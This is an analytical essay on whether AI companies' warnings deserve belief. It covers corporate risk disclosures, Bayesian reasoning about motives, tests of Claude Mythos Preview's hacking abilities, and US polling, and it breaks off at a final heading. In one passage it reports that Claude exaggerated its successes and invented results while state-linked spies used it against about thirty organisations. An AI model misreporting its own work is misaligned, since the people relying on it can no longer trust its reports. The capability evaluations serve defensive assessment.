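Past industries mostly hid the dangers of their products. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American asbestos manufacturer, wrote to an executive at a competitor that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". American cigarette companies ran a newspaper advertisement in 1954 denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades. Exxon publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was, but *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) showed that the company's scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s.

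Judging by this record, a company that warns about its own product deserves more belief than usual, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. The earlier companies were hiding that their products, which worked as advertised, harmed people who could sue them. Most of the AI warnings discussed so far concern future systems or misuse by strangers, and they make the technology sound more capable. An AI company could exaggerate those dangers while keeping quiet about harms its customers are suffering now.

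*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks large companies acknowledge. The researchers collected 539 public documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, then checked which of 24 risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000.

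They also compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk and found no sign that companies acknowledged the most severe risks more often. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, mentioned by 41 of the 100 largest companies. None of the 100 mentioned that power could become concentrated among those who control advanced AI, or that developers racing each other could neglect safety.

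Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, eleven acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. These results bear most directly on the marketing argument, because if talk of rogue AI were an easy way to sell AI, more of these companies would be expected to use it in their public documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the sample because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. Anthropic has since told investors about the risk that AI will concentrate power and wealth, as Nolan reported, which makes it unusual. A company that doesn't mention a risk isn't necessarily hiding it, since its managers may not have recognised it. Still, the typical large company seems to say too little about AI's dangers, and the best-known warnings come from a small group that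 behaves differently.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that supports a statement because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by doing it. The total loss matters less than how much more an insincere person would lose than a sincere one. A $100 million advertising campaign about safety costs a cynical company no more than a worried one, so it is very weak evidence of sincerity.

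Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Losing a month hurts a company that is racing its rivals. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, so the delay is only a moderately good sign that Anthropic's warnings are sincere.

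In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon later labeled the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A cynical company seems unlikely to risk that much business for publicity. The refusal supports what Anthropic says about surveillance and weapons, but it is much weaker evidence for its warnings about extinction.

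Some of the company's calls for caution have required little sacrifice from it so far. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic won't by itself carry out the slowdown that Amodei's essay proposed, because it wants the whole industry to slow down together. He also thought recursive self-improvement, the route to catastrophe that Hubinger feared, was the core of its business plan. Anthropic may sincerely believe that stopping alone would only give less careful rivals the lead, but an insincere company would give the same explanation, so listeners can't use it to judge whether Anthropic is sincere.

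In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested how people respond when a speaker seems to argue against his own interest. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The researchers had given some of them reasons to expect the opposite view, based on the speaker's background or his audience. Those participants judged him less biased and moved further towards his opinion than participants who had expected him to support environmental protection.

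This helps explain why people disagreed sharply about Mythos. People who expect companies to hide the dangers of their products, as the tobacco companies did, will be surprised by a warning and inclined to believe it. The same announcement won't persuade those who accept the marketing argument, because they already expect AI companies to issue warnings. The experiment measured whether people were persuaded, not whether the speaker was right, and a speaker can exploit the effect by pretending to argue against his own interest.

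### How far a motive should change belief

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a motive matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. She also believes that companies warn 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and, because warnings are good publicity, 40 percent of the time when it isn't.

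Suppose 20 of 100 such models are dangerous, and companies warn about 16 of those and 32 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 48 warnings, 16 are correct, so hearing one should raise her estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to 33 percent.

An expensive precaution can be stronger evidence of danger than a warning alone. If companies take the precaution with 50 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of harmless ones, they will take it with 10 of the 20 dangerous models and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. About 56 percent of the models that get the precaution would then be dangerous. The table adds two more cases, and all its figures are invented for illustration.

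| What the company does | How often, if the danger is real | How often, if it isn't | Belief afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Takes a costly precaution | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Gives a warning it would give in any case | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Gives no warning | 20% | 60% | 8% |

The third row shows the cynic's view, in which companies warn about harmless models as often as about dangerous ones. The warning is then worthless as evidence, so the listener's belief that the model is dangerous stays at 20 percent. Even if the motive is purely commercial, she has no reason to think the model safer than she did before the warning.

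The last row would reassure her only about a company that usually warns of real dangers. Most of the companies that Saeri and colleagues studied said nothing about the most severe risks, so she should learn little from their silence. She also should not change her estimate by the same amount each time a company repeats a warning, because a single motive could be behind all of its warnings.

The motive behind a warning affects how much weight it deserves, but not whether it is true. Anyone who suspected that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement was marketing had a fair reason to discount it. But the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was real, and OpenBSD's maintainers could find it in the code and fix it.

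## Testing the evidence before the outcome is known: the Claude Mythos warning

The flaw in OpenBSD was real, but one flaw does not show that Claude Mythos Preview was more dangerous than models anyone could already use. Anthropic had claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos was a leap beyond earlier models. Nobody could know in April 2026 whether attackers would one day do serious damage with such a model. But outsiders could start testing its abilities right away, and by June they could judge half of the claim fairly well.

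The claim has two parts because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer who used to break into systems with their owners' permission, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it to making a lockpick that opens the padlock. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender mostly needs to find flaws and repair them.

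Anthropic gave people some ways to check its claims. It described a few flaws that developers had already repaired, and for many others it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin took the hashes as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't back them up.

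A hash doesn't show how serious a flaw is or how much help the model had in finding it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The friend complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic had left the test conditions and the role of humans unclear.

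### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did get access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded about 70% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

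AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

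These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize Mythos for doing things that would set off an alarm. AISI also let the model start inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. When AISI described its simulations again in July, they still lacked active defenders.

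Other researchers have measured how much defenders hinder AI attackers, though not with Mythos. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41 to 100 percent on undefended test networks. With AI defenders added, the rates fell to between 0 and 55 percent. The AI systems in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied from run to run. They also triggered decoys and left warning signs that a security team could have noticed.

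### Exploiting flaws

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace of progress, a model this good would have arrived around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon after the Mythos announcement, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

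The two intervals overlap a little, but some individual tests show a wide gap. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests whether a model can develop a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos gained full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control, with 2 flaws and the help of proprietary tools. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. The testers had switched off some standard defences for this set, so the success rates would probably be lower in practice.

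Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, and the company ran its own models on both tests. It gave its ExploitBench transcripts to the researchers who built the test, and they verified the results. A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also published ExploitBench scores. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists them as 57.2 for Mythos, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

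A lead of 57 to 41 sounds much smaller than a lead of 21 to 2. The government scores include partial progress towards an attack, while the count of 21 includes only complete attacks. Both are fair measures, but complete attacks matter more to someone worried about criminals, who gain little from an attack that almost works.

Some people in the industry denied that there was a jump. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, argues that the newest models are in line with long-term trends. Its example is a roughly accurate forecast about ordinary programming. AISI measured security tasks directly. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend substantially.

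### Arguing about two different models

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 seemed as good as Mythos, and that OpenAI had released it to the public without a catastrophe. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks and Mythos at 68.6 percent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap is within the margin of error.

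Epoch AI found that much of this argument came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one that AISI and some others had tested and a stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. When AISI tested the stronger version, Mythos moved clearly ahead.

| AISI test | Early Mythos | Stronger Mythos | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | no figure | 71.4% |
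| "The Last Ones" finished | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Many of the tests were also so easy that two models could score near the maximum even if they differed greatly in ability. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow exercises on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, released after the Mythos announcement, were harder, which is why the gap between the models appeared there.

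Some people who believed the warning also overstated the danger. In April, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, explaining that iPhones are especially hard to attack and that Anthropic had not published enough to show that Mythos could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Mythos might find serious flaws in all of these systems and still be unable to combine enough of those flaws to break in.

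He still thought the alarm was justified. He argued that if GPT-5.5 really was as good as Mythos, dangerous abilities were spreading faster than people had thought, a point sceptics had tended to miss. Anthropic had expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and GPT-5.5 put that estimate in doubt within weeks.

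The sceptics' evidence therefore weakened the case for restricting Mythos but strengthened the case for repairing software quickly. If Mythos was no better than its rivals, restricting it would achieve little, and the charge of marketing would look stronger. But the danger to companies depends on how good the available models are, whichever company makes them, so the repairs would be just as urgent.

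### Finding flaws

Models already scored near the maximum on every good test of finding software flaws, so Epoch AI turned to public records. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This increase is weaker evidence of Mythos's ability than it looks, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and more searching finds more flaws with almost any model.

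Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month running an older model and finds 10 serious flaws. It then gets free credits, runs $50,000 worth of Mythos and finds 36. The count has risen by 260 percent, but each flaw now costs about $1,390 to find instead of $1,000. That wouldn't prove that Mythos was worse, since the easiest flaws tend to be found first. To learn how much the model itself contributed, someone would have to test both models on the same code with the same budget.

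Firefox's record suggests that the model and the extra effort both mattered. Its developers fixed 25 security flaws in January 2026 and 423 in April, and credited Mythos with 271 of the April total. That leaves 152 from other sources, about six times January's total.

Mythos was much less useful to the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. They had already checked its code with several AI tools. In May someone with access to Mythos scanned the code for them and sent a report listing five "confirmed" flaws. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that his team accepted only one, of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", though he said he could speak for only one piece of software. He also thought that all modern AI models were now good at finding flaws.

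The usual reply, that curl had few flaws left to find, looks less convincing now. In late May Stenberg expected the year's total to reach about 30 by the end of June, and by November his team had confirmed 81, he reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, found six of them when it scanned the code after Mythos. Mythos clearly missed some flaws, but nobody can say which system is better without knowing how much computing each scan used.

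AISLE had already made the best-known case against Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested small, cheap models on the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one recovered the full reasoning behind the flaw in OpenBSD. Fort argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. Many sceptics then cited his results as proof that cheap models could do what Mythos did.

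Fort had claimed less than that, and he said so. He had cut out the relevant piece of code so the models didn't have to search for it, and his question about OpenBSD hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. He also hadn't asked the models to build a working attack. Two days later, after a critic raised the point, he showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. A model that calls nearly all code flawed will flag the real flaws, but it will also produce too many false alarms for people to check.

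Tests with fewer hints went worse for the older models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security company Semgrep gave several models the right files and simply asked them to find flaws. None found either of the two. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version at University College London. They gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos and let each model try three times per flaw:

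- GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found it in 1 of 18.
- Kimi K2, a Chinese model, never found it.

None of the three found the OpenBSD flaw. But each attempt was limited to 15 minutes per stage, while Anthropic's own search used many attempts in parallel, so this comparison isn't equal either. The Claude result may also be too low, because the technical name that David and Gervais list for "Claude Opus 4.7" contains a date in May 2025, which matches the much older Claude Opus 4.

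A well-designed system can partly make up for a weak model. *Code-Augur* (2026) used a cheap Chinese model to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, in a little over two hours for $1.39. Mythos had already reported the flaw, so the researchers knew there was something to find. Without that knowledge, they might have had to pay for many searches that turned up nothing before finding it.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too. It thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Both would save human experts a lot of time. Even Stenberg noted that hardly any of the roughly twenty ordinary bugs Mythos reported in curl were false alarms.

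### What six months of use added

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations. In November, an independent study by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records to compare firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

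The firms with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent, so the extra flaws were not all trivial. The firms also repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and did not have Mythos, moved much of their effort to other companies' software.

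Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. A share can fall because the total has grown, so the safer conclusion is that publishing many more flaws did not bring more attacks. The drop was largest for flaws already being exploited when they were disclosed, and Mosk suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

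This is good evidence that Mythos helped defenders, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the free credits. It also doesn't test Anthropic's main fear, which was about attackers who have a model like Mythos, since Anthropic had kept Mythos away from attackers as far as it could.

Finding a flaw also does little good until someone fixes it and users install the repair. Security firms interviewed for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) said that boards had started listening but that progress on repairs varied widely. These firms sell help with this problem, so they have reason to stress it, as does Stenberg, who sells support for curl and wants more companies to pay for it. He describes curl's maintainers as overloaded, and most of the reports they receive are now public. In November a free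 scanning service from Anthropic sent them 45 supposed security flaws at once. They confirmed five, all of low severity, and most of the rest were ordinary bugs.

### Checks for other warnings

The dispute over Mythos suggests five checks for any warning about what an AI system can do:

- Outside access: find out whether anyone without a stake in the result has used the system or examined the raw records.
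- The right comparison: compare the system with the best alternative people already have, and make sure the tests used the version that the warning is about.
- Room to improve: ignore small gaps, or the lack of any gap, on a test where several systems score near the maximum.
- Equal spending: give each system the same money, time, tools and hints.
- Realistic conditions: look for defenders, alarms and the other obstacles that an attacker would meet outside a laboratory.

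An earlier warning from Anthropic does well on realistic conditions, because it was based on real attacks rather than simulations, but badly on outside access. In November 2025 the company reported that spies, probably working for the Chinese state, had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders, so outsiders mostly had to take its word. Anthropic did admit that Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the spies and had sometimes made up results.

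The share of work that AI did is also the wrong measure, because it doesn't show how much more the spies achieved than they would have with ordinary hacking tools, which already automate a great deal. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the case significant but one of the first of its kind. It describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies as more typical. In that case, one capable person used Claude and ChatGPT to work much faster but still directed every stage.

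A 2025 working paper from MIT Sloan, a business school, offered even less evidence. The paper, some of whose authors worked for a security company, claimed that AI was behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks these gangs, objected that it described almost every major gang as using AI without giving evidence. It even included Emotet, malware that first appeared in 2014. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism. Readers could have spotted the problem without access to any AI system by asking what evidence from each attack showed that AI was involved.

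CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which estimates that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but cautions that most of them relied on existing methods. The figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not the groups needed AI to carry them out.

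## How the public responds, and whether false alarms cost later warnings their audience

Most people who hear a danger warning hear it on the news and decide roughly how worried to be, without ever looking at a benchmark score or a list of repaired software flaws. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, several pollsters asked Americans how worried they were. Most took the danger seriously, but a poll from earlier that year suggests very few considered AI one of the most important political issues.

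### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. News reports rounded the combined 63 percent to two thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026). His headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the poll's findings, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

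About half of those polled thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Serazio pointed out, though, that a warning can be both sincere and good marketing.

Later that month, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of them may have had human misuse in mind, since 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

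In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

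A poll's margin of error covers only some of the ways its results can be wrong. Public First reported a margin of 2.2 points, the textbook figure for a simple random sample of 2,064 people. An earlier poll by CBS News (2026) also had 2,064 respondents but reported 2.7 points, because CBS allowed for weighting, in which pollsters count some people's answers more than others' to make the sample resemble the population. Neither margin includes errors caused by the kind of people who agree to take surveys or by the wording of the question.

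### How wording changes the result

The number was much lower in a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, where 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the September warnings, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. Still, much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked.

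| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, September | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
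| Politico, September | Almost certain | 17% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 2 percent can still reasonably be very concerned, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. Quinnipiac would count that person among its 73 percent, but The Argument would not include her in its 27 percent. "Moderate risk" is even vaguer, since it could mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another.

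Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Politico reported on a poll with two options, pausing development because AI is already "good enough" or continuing because of the benefits, and 48 percent chose the pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing may want something in between.

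Offering a neutral answer can have a similar effect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent expected the reverse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 39 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, while 35 percent chose a middle answer, "equal". The two questions also differ in other ways, so the middle answer may explain only part of the gap.

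But offering an extra option doesn't always reduce the share of people who choose the alarming answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent chose "too quickly" in February, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, even though 16 percent told Pew they were not sure. The other two answers drew fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll, with 19 percent saying the pace was about right and 2 percent saying "too slowly". People who think AI is moving too fast seem fairly settled in that view, while some who call the pace about right may have no firm opinion.

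When surveys ask people to agree or disagree with one statement at a time, majorities can agree with both favorable and unfavorable claims about AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it will have valuable ones. A headline reporting only one of these results could be accurate and still mislead readers.

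Android Central (2025) described an odder pair of results from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Most thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, but 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can hold both views, for example by expecting a government to misuse a fairly limited system, but it seems more likely that many people answered each question without checking whether their answers fit together.

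Surveys that ask only about AI also make it seem more prominent in people's minds than it is. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent).

Finally, adding a condition to a survey question can make it easier to agree with. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect good safeguards could also give that answer, so the result doesn't show how many Americans expect the harm.

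### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but more than nine in ten of them did not list AI as one of their top two issues. Only 6 percent of all voters listed AI, and about 2 percent both listed it and thought extinction likely, so most of those who listed AI probably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

One explanation is that people find it easy to answer "likely" without fully meaning it. Another is that they mean it but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was self-driving trucks.

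Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He and his colleagues noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. An experiment by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, fits this explanation. They showed 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often didn't know about problems that start earlier, such as how developers collect data.

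That makes a high rating of AI's importance weak evidence of political pressure. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But they could give that rating to any number of goals, and about as many gave it to protecting workers. The Argument asked voters to choose, as they must in an election.

### Change over time

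The best evidence on whether a warning changed people's minds comes from asking the same people the same question twice, since a single poll can't show a change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February–March 2026, before Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos, and about 1,300 in June–July, after it. Of these, 1,241 took part in both rounds.

The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42 percent before the Mythos warning and 39 percent after it, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, too large a change to be chance. Data centers affect people's electricity bills and neighborhoods, so this may be another case of opinion changing once people can see AI's effects. In *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (Talking Points Memo,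 2026), Josh Marshall argues that fear of extinction and anger about data centers are separate kinds of opposition.

The Annenberg result suggests that the Mythos warning did not make Americans gloomier about AI overall. Annenberg did not ask about extinction or cyberattacks, though, so people could have become more worried about either without changing their overall view. Both rounds also ended before the September warnings.

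In longer poll series, worry rose sharply early on and has changed little since. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in 2023, but ChatGPT had only just become popular, so the series can't be used to separate their effects. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of people in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll expected more harm than good from AI, up 11 points in a year. By the end of September, after the most alarming month of warnings so far, the share was 53 percent.

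Fear of extinction has been less steady. MarketingProfs reported that 36 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about it in late 2024, and YouGov recorded an increase during 2025. The later rise has come mostly from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

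The share of Americans confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). But it fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. If people increasingly react to AI as supporters of a party, the same warning may persuade one party's supporters but not the other's.

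### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50 percent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent.

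This question wasn't about catastrophe, and it was asked before the warnings of 2026. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in September 2026, after the same week of warnings that American pollsters asked about.

### Distrusting a company but believing its warning

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. At least 47 percent must have given both answers (74 + 73 − 100). These answers are compatible if people can trust AI leaders on some matters and distrust them on others.

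People can believe that a warning is sincere without trusting the speaker to be careful or to act in their interest. If the head of a chemical plant says a tank might explode, the neighbours may believe him because they already think he runs the plant badly. In the May CBS poll, 78 percent of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging AI use in order to "give themselves more power". People who think that have little reason to doubt that the companies would build something dangerous.

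A warning can also gain credibility because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, as in the 1978 experiment with the politician's speech. Many people fear AI for reasons unrelated to what executives say, including films and their own experience with chatbots, so the 73 percent who were concerned had not necessarily believed or even heard a company's warning.

Distrust probably has more effect on what people want done. In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A company that warns of danger and then asks to manage it may convince the public that the danger is real but not that the company should be the one to manage it.

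### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

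Hoes and Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits, then measured how concerned they were about different risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophes but did not make them less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophes whichever headlines they saw.

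This is good evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, that people can only worry so much and so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about other harms. But participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, without having to give anything up. Newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited days, so extinction could still crowd out discrimination there even if readers can worry about both. An experiment on readers also can't test Lee Vinsel's complaint, which was about researchers who choose the wrong subjects.

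Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the headlines but not the speaker. To measure how much the speaker matters, an experimenter could show everyone the same warning but vary whether it is attributed to an AI company's chief executive, an employee who has resigned, or a professor with no stake in the company. Asking participants separately whether the speaker was sincere and whether the danger was real would show whether people who suspect marketing also dismiss the danger. The Politico poll can't settle that, because people may have chosen "marketing" for reasons that also affect how worried they are about AI.

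### Evidence for the cry-wolf effect

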